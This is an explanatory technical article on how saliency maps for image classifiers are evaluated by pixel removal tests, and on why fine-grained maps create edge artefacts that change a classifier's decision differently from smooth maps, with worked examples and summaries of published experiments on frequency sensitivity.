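# Perturbation artefacts in saliency map evaluation: why smooth and fine-grained maps change an image classifier's decision differently

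## Saliency maps and the pixel removal test

A saliency map is a grid of non-negative scores that estimate how much each pixel of an image matters to an image classifier's output. A map overlaid in colour on a photograph of a dog might be bright on the dog's head and dark on the lawn. Developers and auditors use such maps to find out whether a classifier relies on the dog or on the lawn. To check the map itself, they usually run a pixel removal test, in which they replace pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how the classifier's output changes.

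A known weakness of the test is that blacking out pixels can change the classifier's output whatever those pixels showed, because a photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Scattered specks tend to affect the output more than smooth patches do, so a map's texture can raise or lower its score regardless of its content. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, measured this perturbation artefact in two standard networks and proposed a correction.

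### Classifiers and their layers

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, x, and returns a class score, f_c(x), for each class c. A network for ImageNet, the labelled photo collection used in most experiments of this kind, returns 1,000 scores. The classifier's decision is the class with the highest score, called the top class. Many programs then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and papers differ on whether they track scores or probabilities. Grabska-Barwińska uses scores because the probability hardly responds to small changes in the input when the classifier is very confident.

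The classifiers are convolutional networks. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the grids of values it receives and outputs one new grid, or channel, per filter. Every few layers, the network halves the width and height of the grids. VGG-16, one of Grabska-Barwińska's two networks, halves them by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. The other, ResNet-50, mostly does so by moving the filter two positions at a time. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the grids have the following sizes, in Grabska-Barwińska's numbering of the layers.

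| Grid size | VGG-16 layers | ResNet-50 layers | Image pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 1–2 | none | 1 × 1 |
| 112 × 112 | 3–4 | 1 | 2 × 2 |
| 56 × 56 | 5–7 | 2–3 | 4 × 4 |
| 28 × 28 | 8–10 | 4–7 | 8 × 8 |
| 14 × 14 | 11–13 | 8–13 | 16 × 16 |
| 7 × 7 | none | 14–17 | 32 × 32 |

A saliency map computed at the top of ResNet-50 therefore has only 49 values, which must be interpolated to 224 × 224. Interpolation makes the map smooth even if the evidence in the image is not. A map computed at the input has a separate value for every pixel, so it can change abruptly from one pixel to the next.

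### Five common maps

Five methods account for most of the maps in the experiments on this artefact:

- The input gradient is the rate at which a class score changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built image-specific saliency maps from it.
- Gradient × input multiplies that rate by the pixel's value. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of what setting the input to zero would do to the output.
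- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a reference image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, use a black reference and 25 steps.
- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.
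- Grad-CAM takes a late layer, weights each channel by its average gradient, and adds up the channels at each position of the coarse grid.

Some of these methods give signed values, with negative numbers for pixels that count against the class. Grabska-Barwińska calls the signed version an attribution map and takes its absolute value to get a saliency map.

A classifier with two pixels and two classes shows how the first two methods differ. Let the scores be f_A = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and f_B = 4x₁ − x₂, and let the image be x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.9. Then f_A = 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 and f_B = 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the decision is A. The gradient of f_A is 3 for the first pixel and 2 for the second, which puts the first pixel on top. Gradient × input gives 0.6 and 1.8, which puts the second on top. Now black out one pixel. Without x₁ the scores are 1.8 and −0.9, and the decision stays A. Without x₂ they are 0.6 and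 0.8, and the decision flips to B. Gradient × input had the right order for this purpose. (The plain gradient isn't wrong; it ranks pixels by the effect of a small change, and blacking out a bright pixel is a large one.)

In a linear classifier like this one, blacking out a pixel lowers the score by exactly that pixel's gradient × input value, and blacking out several lowers it by the sum, regardless of where the pixels lie or what shape they form. This does not hold for deep networks. Grabska-Barwińska considers networks of rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Without constant offset terms, such a network has a score of the same form, f_c(x) = Σ w_ck(x)·x_k, except that the weights depend on the image. Blacking out some pixels can therefore change the weights on all the others, so the shape of the blacked-out region can matter.

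### Removing pixels in order

The pixel removal test is meant to measure a saliency map's faithfulness, meaning how well the map reflects what the classifier used. For an ordinary photograph, nobody has a list of the pixels the network used. Asking people whether a map looks right measures how sensible it seems to them, not how faithful it is. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. A classifier may use the road as evidence for "car", and a map that shows this would score lower against a human-drawn box around the car.

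Removal tests are among the most popular ways to evaluate explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. They count 75 references for tests that alter the input guided by an explanation. Only tests against datasets with known answers have more references, at 119.

The procedure is short:

1. Compute the saliency map and sort the pixels by their scores.
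2. Replace the first batch of pixels with an infill, such as black, a mean colour or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record its output for the original top class.
4. Replace the next batch and repeat.

The test plots the classifier's output against the share of pixels replaced, and the result is often summarised as the area under the curve. Suppose the probability of "dog" starts at 0.9 and, when pixels are replaced in the order given by one map, falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 with each further quarter of the pixels. With a second map's order, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The areas are about 0.29 and 0.54. Since both orders replace the highest-scoring pixels first, the smaller area counts as the better result.

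The general form of the test for colour images comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, whose journal version appeared in 2016. An earlier method had flipped single black-or-white pixels. Samek and colleagues treated the map as an ordered list of locations, filled a block of 9 × 9 pixels at each location with random values, and stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image. Their summary is the area over the curve, which averages the fall in the output f across the L + 1 points of the curve:

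AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L.

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the final figure is the mean over all test images (5,040 from each of three datasets). A steep early fall gives a large value. Because the experiment replaced whole blocks, no gap was narrower than nine pixels, however speckled the map. Many later tests replace individual pixels and have no such minimum.

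Samek and colleagues removed the most relevant regions first. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) lists both this order and its reverse as standard. With a good map, most-important-first removal should change the decision early, and least-important-first removal should change it late because the first batches removed should be background. Grabska-Barwińska runs both orders but, instead of the usual curve, reports how much of the image has been removed when the top class changes (the decision flip).

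Petsiuk and colleagues gave the test the two forms that most papers now report, deletion and insertion. Deletion sets the top-ranked pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, until the image is black, and computes the area under the probability curve, where a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels, top-ranked first, so a larger area is better. Halfway through insertion, the top-ranked half of the pixels are original and the rest are blurred. Removing the least important pixels first and filling them in with blur produces the same image at the halfway point, so insertion is that test run backwards.

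Insertion uses a blurred canvas because pixels added to a plain one can form a misleading outline (an oval may look like a balloon), and blur reduces this problem. Petsiuk and colleagues rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion begins far from it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that both curves depend on the replacement value.

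In Petsiuk and colleagues' own comparison on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 on deletion and 0.677 on insertion. Their method, RISE, which builds a map from the classifier's responses to thousands of randomly masked copies of the image, scored 0.108 and 0.727. The deletion scores differ by only 0.015, so the side effects of removing pixels could close the gap if they affected one method's maps slightly more than the other's.

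### The shape of the gap

The usual test uses the map only as a removal order; nobody adds the map to the image. At each step the program picks a threshold and builds a mask m, with 1 for every pixel whose score lies above the threshold and 0 for the rest. The classifier then receives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·r,

where r is the infill. Double every score in the map, or square it, and x′ stays the same, because the order stays the same. What carries over from the map into the image is the outline of the region above the threshold. A smooth map produces a few solid gaps, while a grainy one produces dots.

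This difference is one of spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly values vary across an image. A blurred blob half as wide as the picture has a low frequency, because its values rise and fall only once from side to side. A speckle pattern, in which neighbouring pixels differ at random, contains every frequency up to the highest a pixel grid can hold, one cycle every two pixels. Sharp edges also contain high frequencies, so even a blob-shaped gap has some along its rim if it is filled with plain black.

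Removing a tenth of a 224 × 224 image takes out about 5,000 pixels. If they form one square, 71 pixels on a side, the gap has a border 284 pixels long. Isolated pixels have four edges each, so removing the same number as scattered dots creates a total border of about 20,000 pixels, roughly seventy times as long.

Saliency maps from different methods vary widely in texture. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports the file sizes of maps for VGG-16 saved as JPEGs, a format that uses most of its bytes on fine detail. Maps from occlusion, a method that covers one 32 × 32 patch at a time and records the effect, averaged 698 bytes, while Integrated Gradients maps averaged 5,795 bytes. The review uses file size to gauge how easily people can read a map, but file size also roughly indicates spatial frequency.

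### Lost information or strange input

If the output drops sharply once a tenth of the pixels are gone, those pixels may have held the evidence, which the test is meant to detect. Alternatively, the altered image may lie so far from the training data that the output no longer means much, a possibility that Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) raise against pixel perturbation in general in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that both causes contribute to the drop, and attributes the second to the isolation of single pixels.

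*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* compares three saliency methods by removing the most important pixels first. Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest initial drop in class score, which makes it the most faithful method at that stage under the test's criterion. One image, of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, lost most of its class score after 10% of its pixels were replaced, but still looked almost intact to a person. The review calls the result an adversarial example, an image whose visible content plainly disagrees with the network's output. This happened even though the pixels were filled in with a simple inpainting routine, chosen to avoid visible artefacts. The coarser occlusion maps led to no such images.

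ResNet-50 classifies 76.68% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. So most of what a network needs to name the object was still in the remaining tenth of the pixels. A retrained network may pick up cues that the original ignored, so the comparison is imperfect, but a difference of 63 points is hard to explain by lost information alone.

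Random pixels also form a very fine pattern, and the shape of the erased area affects how much information is lost. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, retrained networks on bird photographs with half of each image erased. Accuracy was 71% when the erased pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Scattered removal leaves far more usable information than a solid gap, but in Hooker and colleagues' experiment it still ruined the accuracy of a network that had not been trained on such images. An ordinary removal test keeps the original network, so its curve reflects both the lost information and the network's lack of training on altered images.

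## How the shape of the removed region disturbs the classifier

According to *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), blurring an image, filling parts of it with a constant colour, adding noise and cropping all remove evidence, but each also introduces new evidence that the classifier can use. The amount of new evidence depends partly on the shape of the removed regions. A smooth map produces compact regions because it gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, while a fine-grained map produces scattered ones.

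### Counting the edges

Suppose a test removes 4,096 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, or 8.2% of it. If the removed pixels form separate square blocks, each s pixels wide, there are 4,096/s² blocks, each with a perimeter of 4s pixels, so the total boundary is 16,384/s pixels. Halving the width of the blocks therefore doubles the total boundary.

| Shape of the 4,096 removed pixels | Boundary, in pixel-edges | 3 × 3 neighbourhoods that mix removed and intact pixels |
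|---|---|---|
| One block of 64 × 64 | 256 | 512 (1%) |
| 64 blocks of 8 × 8 | 2,048 | 4,096 (8%) |
| Pixels chosen at random | about 15,000 | about 27,000 (54%) |
| Isolated pixels | 16,384 | up to 36,864 (73%) |

A random choice falls a little short of the maximum because some of the chosen pixels touch. If a share p of the pixels is removed at random, two neighbours are on opposite sides of an edge with probability 2p(1 − p), and the image has 99,904 pairs of neighbours. The last column uses 3 × 3 neighbourhoods because VGG-16's filters are that size. With one compact hole, nearly every filter position covers either untouched photograph or plain infill, whereas more than half cover a mixture of the two when random pixels are removed.

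Samek and colleagues removed pixels in blocks, which limited the number of edges between removed and intact pixels. Their 100 blocks of 9 × 9 pixels have at most 3,600 such edges, whereas 8,100 isolated pixels would have 32,400.

Comparing the masks by spatial frequency leads to the same conclusion. A mask of zeros and ones, with a share p of ones, has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.075 here however the ones are arranged. Their arrangement only determines how this variance is spread over the frequencies. For random pixels it is spread evenly, so three quarters of it is above one cycle per four pixels in at least one direction. For the single 64 × 64 block, only about 1% is in that range.

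### From the map to the mask

The disturbance depends on the frequency content of the thresholded mask, and a map can have fine texture without it affecting the mask much. Suppose the scores fall by 0.01 per pixel with distance from the dog's head, and a faint ripple adds or subtracts up to 0.02. The ripple can push a pixel across the threshold only if the pixel lies within two pixels of the smooth contour, so the removed region remains a single hole with a ragged edge. In general, the ragged band extends on either side of the contour by the ripple's amplitude divided by the map's slope.

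On a plateau the slope is close to zero, so the same formula gives a very wide band. Ripples too faint to notice in a colour overlay then determine the whole removal order, and the removal produces speckle. Many maps have such a plateau in the background, where all the scores are low. A map that looks smooth can therefore produce compact holes when its top-ranked pixels are removed and scattered holes when its bottom-ranked ones are.

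When pixels have exactly the same score, the shape of the removed region can depend on how the software orders them. Grad-CAM usually sets negative values to zero, so large areas can be tied at zero. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, point out that the usual ranking adds tied pixels to the mask in an arbitrary order, and they prefer to add them all at once. Ties also occur near the top of the ranking. In *endoExplain*, a protocol for checking heatmaps on colonoscopy images, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) removed the top 20% of pixels, and in 1,233 of 6,000 maps the cut-off fell within a group of tied pixels. They filled the remaining quota with a fixed shuffle of pixel positions, which tends to spread the removed pixels over the tied area, whereas taking the pixels row by row would have removed a solid band. Neither method is based on what the classifier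 used, and few papers report which one their software applies.

### Random removal does too well

If edges alone can lower the classifier's output, then removing pixels in random order should look like a good explanation, because few removal orders create more edges. Several groups have observed this.

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) evaluated their method FullGrad, which adds up maps from the input and the layers of a network. They began with the usual test on VGG-16 and ImageNet, blacking out the most salient pixels and measuring the change in output. Several saliency methods changed the output about as much as random removal did. Srinivas and Fleuret attributed this to the black pixels, which create high-frequency edges. Random removal scatters many of these edges over the image, and they disrupt the network's output. The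 test therefore can't tell whether a map has located the evidence the network uses or the output changed only because of the added edges.

They add that the same effect is present in earlier large experiments, including the one by Samek and colleagues. That experiment supports them only in part. Samek and colleagues also used a random order as a baseline, but it shuffled whole 9 × 9 blocks. Two of their three methods beat it on all three datasets. The third, gradient maps, fell below it only on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the classifier having been trained on a different collection, which made its gradients on these photographs unreliable. The maps may therefore have done worse than random removal because they were bad.

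Grabska-Barwińska's measurements on VGG-16 fit Srinivas and Fleuret's account better. When she removed the most important pixels first, the decision flipped after about 4% of the image's signal was gone, whichever map ranked the pixels, including plain gradients and FullGrad. In her view, high-frequency patterns tend to destroy a network's performance wherever they are in the image, which makes it hard to distinguish removal guided by a sensible explanation from random removal.

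Wang and Wang make a more direct comparison in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. They removed pixels from ImageNet photographs either in Grad-CAM's order, most important first, or in random order. Random removal lowered VGG-16's accuracy and class score faster. If a faster drop meant a better explanation, a random order would explain VGG-16 better than Grad-CAM does.

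Wang and Wang then tested six saliency methods, once with zeros as the infill and once with random noise. With both infills, random removal caused a fast drop at the start, but its advantage shrank as the removed share grew. The plain gradient, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation consistently beat the other three methods. DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation are variants of the gradient that filter out negative values on the way back through the network. The top-ranked pixels of all three winning methods lie isolated, while the other three methods, including Grad-CAM, mark connected patches. The pattern was the same with noise as with zeros, so the problem isn't specific to black infill.

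This grouping is suggestive but not conclusive. The three fine-grained methods may have done best because they find the decisive pixels, which are too small for a coarse map to isolate. Texture and method vary together in any comparison between methods, so separating their effects requires changing the texture while keeping everything else the same.

The same caution applies to medical images. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco tested five methods related to Grad-CAM on 1,000 colonoscopy images. For each method, they replaced the fifth of the pixels ranked highest by the heatmap with a mean colour. As a control, they deleted a random fifth of each image 20 times. They found that the random deletions also lowered the class score for "polyp", and concluded that a drop after deletion is weak evidence that a map has marked anything specific. A doctor who saw only the drop for the heatmap would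 probably have taken it as confirmation of the map.

### Scattering the removal inside one region

Wang and Wang made an attempt to change the texture alone. Their reference experiment keeps Grad-CAM's choice of region but throws away its order inside the region:

1. Rank the pixels with Grad-CAM and take the top N as the reference region.
2. Remove n of these N pixels, chosen at random.
3. Compare the fall in output with that from removing Grad-CAM's own top n, and with that from removing n random pixels anywhere in the image.

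They varied N from 15,000 to 30,000, or roughly 30% to 60% of a 224 × 224 image, and let n grow from 0 to N. When n reaches N, the whole region is removed and the mask is the same as Grad-CAM's. If N were the entire image, the procedure would be plain random removal. On average, a share n/N of the removed pixels also belongs to Grad-CAM's top n. With N = 15,000 and n = 7,500, for example, half of the removed pixels are in Grad-CAM's top 7,500 and the other half rank lower.

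If only the content of the pixels mattered and Grad-CAM's ranking were right, random removal within the region should do less damage than removal in Grad-CAM's order, because it swaps half of the best pixels for worse ones. Instead, for every N tested, it lowered VGG-16's accuracy and score faster than both removal in Grad-CAM's order and random removal over the whole image.

If Grad-CAM's top 7,500 pixels formed a square, its boundary would be about 350 pixel-edges long. Scattering 7,500 removals through a 15,000-pixel region in the same part of the picture creates about 15,000 pixel-edges, around forty times as many, and the output falls faster. Scattering them over the whole image creates even more, about 25,000, yet the output falls more slowly. The amount of edge therefore can't fully explain how fast the output falls, and the location of the removed pixels must matter too. This gives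 Grad-CAM some support, because it shows that the region it picked does contain things the network uses.

Wang and Wang also plotted the gap between scattered removal and Grad-CAM's order. The gap was widest when about half of the region had been removed, whatever the region's size. Scattered removal should also create the most edge at this point, since 2p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½. Beyond it, the holes start to merge and the edges between them disappear. This match is only limited evidence that edges cause the gap, because the two masks are identical when nothing has been removed and when the entire region has been removed, so the gap had to peak somewhere in between.

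Wang and Wang acknowledge another weakness. Such an experiment varies which area is removed, how isolated the removed pixels are, and how many there are, and changing one of these changes another. At n = 7,500, scattered removal deletes half the pixels across the whole 15,000-pixel region, while Grad-CAM's order deletes the top-ranked half and leaves the rest intact. Losing half the pixels throughout the region may disturb the classifier more than losing the dog's whole head and none of its body. The retraining experiment by Song and colleagues makes this unlikely, since scattered gaps left more usable information than a solid one.

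Sagemüller and Verdier also tested masks that don't come from a ranking, using an optimiser to search for them directly. It looked for pairs of growing masks, one keeping ResNet-50's decision for as long as possible and a closely matching one changing it as early as possible. With little smoothing, the search produced a cluster of masks with very high scores, which they regard as adversarial, meaning that the masks exploit a quirk of the network and mark nothing relevant. The cluster vanished once they blurred the masks with a filter of 5 pixels or more. Their explanation is that smoothing keeps the masked image free of sharp edges that were absent from the original photograph. The test covered only 100 photographs, and an optimiser will find shapes that no saliency method would produce by accident, so it is better evidence of how far shape can mislead a network than of how far it usually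 does. With very strong smoothing, however, the mask in one example moved into a corner of the picture, where three quarters of its soft rim lay outside the frame and did not count against it.

### Removing the least important pixels instead

Srinivas and Fleuret responded to the failed test by turning it round. For a given k, they replaced the k least salient pixels with black, ran VGG-16 (a version with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network) and recorded the output for the most confident class. Their measure is the absolute fractional change,

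|f(x′) − f(x)| / |f(x)|,

where x is the original photograph and x′ the altered one. A smaller change is better. They compared FullGrad with Grad-CAM, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on the ImageNet validation set, and used random removal to estimate the effect of the artefacts alone. FullGrad changed the output least.

Srinivas and Fleuret argue for the new order because maps no longer score better for creating artefacts. In the usual order, anything that lowers the classifier's output improves a map's score, including artefacts. In the reversed order, artefacts worsen the score. They claim only that the new test "partially decouples" the artefacts from the removal of salient pixels.

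Reversing the removal order only partially corrects for the disturbance. The network still reacts to the edges, but the reaction now counts against a map instead of in its favour. Suppose two maps both rank the whole background below the dog, and the network makes no use of the background. Removing the background pixels then removes no evidence with either map, so any change in the output comes entirely from the disturbance, and the map with the smoother background order wins. Between two good maps, the reversed test can therefore end up measuring little except texture, whereas the usual order would remove at least some real evidence.

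Random removal is also a much weaker baseline when the least relevant pixels are removed first. It creates nearly as many edges as possible, which hurts its score in this order but helps when the most relevant pixels are removed first. In a recent test on 100 ImageNet classes, *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) removed irrelevant pixels first, and all the methods, including Grad-CAM, beat random removal. This result is hard to interpret because a smooth map that highlighted something irrelevant might also have beaten random removal. A fairer control would match the texture of the map being tested.

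The same paper reveals a smaller problem with Srinivas and Fleuret's measure, which uses the absolute value of the change in class score. RISE and an occlusion method did best when only a small share of pixels was removed, because removing a few irrelevant pixels made the classifier more accurate. If removing such pixels raises the class score, the measure penalises the map as much as it would for an equal fall.

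Guided Backpropagation is the clearest example of a method whose ranking depends on whether the most or least salient pixels are removed first. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Excitations*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2022) compared it with FullGrad, three relatives of Grad-CAM and their own method on VGG-16 and AlexNet, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs. Guided Backpropagation did best over most of the range when they removed the most salient pixels, up to 1% of the image. When they removed the least salient pixels, up to 10%, it came last everywhere, and some of its results fell below the plotted range.

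Ying and colleagues kept the removed area small, expecting this to avoid edge artefacts. A small area limits the total amount of edge, but that amount can still differ greatly between methods. On a 224 × 224 image, 1% is about 500 pixels, which have some 2,000 pixel-edges if they are isolated and about 90 if they form a square. Removing 1% in the order of the best map had a large effect on VGG-16 and ImageNet, where it cut the average probability by 0.54, but on the cats and dogs it cut it by only 0.10.

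Texture could explain both of Guided Backpropagation's results, since removing isolated pixels lowers the output in either order. However, the method mostly marks outlines, so it may give very low scores to the flat interior of an object. Removing the lowest-scored 10% of pixels may then also lower the output by removing parts of the cat. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and both probably contribute.

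The insertion and deletion scores in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Changes that made the maps smoother improved the insertion score, which corresponds to least-important-first removal, by 2.14% on average and worsened the deletion score by 11.8%. *Smooth Deep Saliency* suggests that the deletion score may have worsened because of uneven downsampling in the original network, which gives some pixels more weight than others.

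The most telling evidence comes from a test in which Grabska-Barwińska perturbed each image using saliency maps made for other images. These maps have a realistic texture but no relevant content. The smoother they were, the more of the image she could remove before the classifier's decision flipped, whether she started with the parts the map ranked most important or least important. A late flip lowers a map's score when the most important parts are removed first but raises it when the least important are removed first, so the second order favours smooth maps even when they were made for a different image.

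## Why classifiers react more to fine patterns than to smooth ones

Even a single filter can react more strongly to scattered gaps than to a solid one. Take a row of pixels that all have the value 1, and the filter

y_i = 2x_i − x_(i−1) − x_(i+1),

which compares each pixel with its two neighbours. On the intact row it returns 0 everywhere. Now set four pixels to zero. If the four are adjacent, the filter responds only at the two ends of the gap, with 1 just outside and −1 just inside, and the absolute responses add up to 4. If the four lie well apart, each produces −2 at its own position and 1 on either side, and the total is 16. A rectified linear unit would discard the negative values and leave 2 and 8, which is the same ratio.

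The filter responds only at boundaries, so lengthening the gap does not change the total response. A run of 400 zeros still gives 4, while 400 separate zeros give 1,600. The filter multiplies a wave of ω radians per pixel by 2 − 2cos ω, which is 0 for a uniform row, 0.59 for a wave that repeats every eight pixels, and 4 for pixels that alternate between two values.

Other filters react more strongly to the solid gap. With a plain average of three neighbouring pixels, the absolute changes total 4 in both cases, but their squares add up to 3.1 for the solid gap and 1.3 for the separate pixels, because the effects of neighbouring missing pixels add up in the same outputs. A trained network can contain both kinds of filter, so its reaction to speckle depends on the mix of filters and on how later layers process their outputs.

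### From one filter to the whole network

Let g_k be the gradient of the class score at pixel k, and d_k the change that the test makes to that pixel, which is r_k − x_k for a removed pixel and 0 for the rest. For small changes,

f(x + d) − f(x) ≈ Σ_k g_k·d_k.

For example, suppose four pixels all have the value 1 and the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1). Blacking out the first two changes the score by −1 + 1 = 0, and blacking out the first and third changes it by −2. With the smoother gradient (1, 1, −1, −1), blacking out the adjacent pair changes the score by −2 and blacking out the separated pair changes it by 0. The harm therefore depends on whether the pattern matches the gradient, not on the pattern alone.

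Parseval's theorem turns this into a statement about frequencies. It says that an inner product keeps its value under the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves:

Σ_k g_k·d_k = Σ_ω G(ω)*·D(ω).

Here G and D are the Fourier transforms of the gradient and the change, scaled to preserve lengths, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. A frequency contributes only if both the gradient and the change contain it. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) proved in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that G is also the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier components. So G(ω) is the rate at which the score changes as the wave of frequency ω in the image grows.

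The terms of the sum can cancel, so the change in the score also depends on the pattern's position. In the four-pixel example with the finer gradient, blacking out the second and fourth pixels would raise the score by 2. The mean squared change in the score over every possible position, with the pattern wrapping round at the edges, is exactly Σ_ω |G(ω)|²·|D(ω)|².

On a uniformly grey image, Σ|D|² in this formula, like the variance of the mask, doesn't depend on how the blacked-out pixels are arranged. If a network were equally sensitive to all frequencies, every arrangement would change its score by the same amount on average. A texture effect therefore requires either an uneven gradient spectrum or a failure of the first-order approximation. The approximation does fail to some extent, because blacking out a pixel is a large change and alters the weights on the other pixels, so the formula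 helps identify which patterns are likely to matter but predicts the size of their effect poorly.

### What photographs contain

Most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies, and it falls off quickly at higher ones. Krishnamachari and colleagues note that a photograph stripped of its low and middle frequencies typically looks empty unless someone increases the contrast. Training photographs therefore differ a great deal in broad patterns of light and dark, and a network has to learn to tolerate many of those differences. For example, a shadow across half a lawn is common in photographs, but nothing in normal training teaches a network to ignore five thousand black dots.

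Fine detail helps the network classify images, so the network can't disregard it. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet models on heavily filtered photographs. Models given only high frequencies, in images that looked nearly blank to a person, reached about 50% accuracy, while those given only blobs of colour reached more than 30%. The useful high-frequency signal is faint, so a moderately strong speckle pattern can swamp it.

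Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, compared the spectra of small images with the gradient spectra of networks trained on them. The images had far more of their content at low frequencies than the gradients did. Pooling and striding also add high frequencies to the gradient, so part of this mismatch comes from the network's design rather than from anything useful in the images.

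### Adding one frequency at a time

Yin and colleagues measured a classifier's sensitivity to each frequency directly. They added a wave of a single frequency, with a fixed norm and a random sign, to each colour channel of the test images and recorded the classifier's error rate. They repeated this for other frequencies and plotted the error rates as a heat map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

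The CIFAR-10 experiments used perturbations with a norm of 4 on 1,000 random test images, each 32 × 32 pixels and from one of ten classes. The ImageNet experiments used a norm of 15.7 on the whole validation set, with ResNet-50 as the network. These norms correspond to typical changes of 0.125 and 0.07 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Blacking out n mid-grey pixels produces a perturbation with a norm of 0.5√n, so a removal test passes 15.7 after about 1,000 pixels, or 2% of an ImageNet image.

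The normally trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on both datasets. At a norm of 15.7, some waves raised the ImageNet error above 70%. At 24, some raised it above 90%, although a person could still recognise the pictures. At 40, the error was at least 95% over a large area around the centre of the map.

These results are consistent with the different effects of solid holes and speckle in removal tests. For a single 64 × 64 hole in a 224 × 224 image, about 80% of the mask's variance lies at three cycles per image or fewer in each direction, close to the middle of the heat map. For the same number of randomly scattered pixels, the share is about 0.1%. However, the ImageNet map at 15.7 only covers frequencies up to 31 cycles per image, or waves about seven pixels long, and much of the energy in speckle is at higher frequencies. The map is therefore stronger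 evidence that very smooth patterns have little effect than that the finest patterns have the most.

Yin and colleagues also tested two other ways of training. Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training images. Adversarial training uses images that an algorithm has altered slightly to mislead the network as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, both made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. When the researchers added random noise with a norm of 8, restricted to the 3 × 3 lowest frequencies, the normally trained network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

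The same reversal appears with everyday damage to CIFAR-10 images. Random noise has relatively more energy at high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and contrast changes act mostly at low frequencies. The table gives error rates in per cent, and those for damaged images are averaged over five severity levels.

| Test images | Normal training | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training |
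|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.8 |
| Shot noise | 32.3 | 7.7 | 17.3 |
| Impulse noise | 45.7 | 16.9 | 31.2 |
| Fog | 10.0 | 28.1 | 27.4 |
| Contrast | 17.8 | 43.0 | 23.0 |

On ImageNet, noise augmentation cut ResNet-50's error under Gaussian noise from 55% to 30% but raised its error in fog from 43% to 53%. The architecture stayed the same, so training alone can change which patterns a classifier handles badly.

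A perturbation's frequency content doesn't fully determine its effect on a classifier. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. This made the network less accurate on fog itself, with accuracy at the highest severity falling from 74% to 46%. The noise and the fog share a spectrum but differ in how their waves line up. Two removal masks with equal spectra could differ in the same way, so a mask's spectrum alone may not be enough to predict its effect.

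### Reading the sensitivity off the gradient

Krishnamachari and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to each frequency using only the gradient, whereas a heat map requires thousands of altered images per frequency. They take the gradient's Fourier transform, square the magnitudes, and add them up in rings around the lowest frequency. Each ring's share of the total power is the model's Fourier sensitivity at that frequency, and they average this share over 1,000 validation images.

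ImageNet models with normal training were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, most of all to middle ones. ResNet-18's sensitivity fell at high frequencies, and InceptionV3's was skewed towards low ones. On CIFAR-10, sensitivity peaked at high frequencies.

An outer ring contains more components than an inner one, so a flat gradient spectrum would give a curve that rises over most of the range. If the curve peaks in the middle instead, the gradient's power per component is already falling beyond the peak. For such a network, the first-order formula predicts less harm from the finest parts of a speckle pattern than from its middle frequencies. If speckle still does great damage, the cause is probably in part the network's non-linear response to images unlike its training data.

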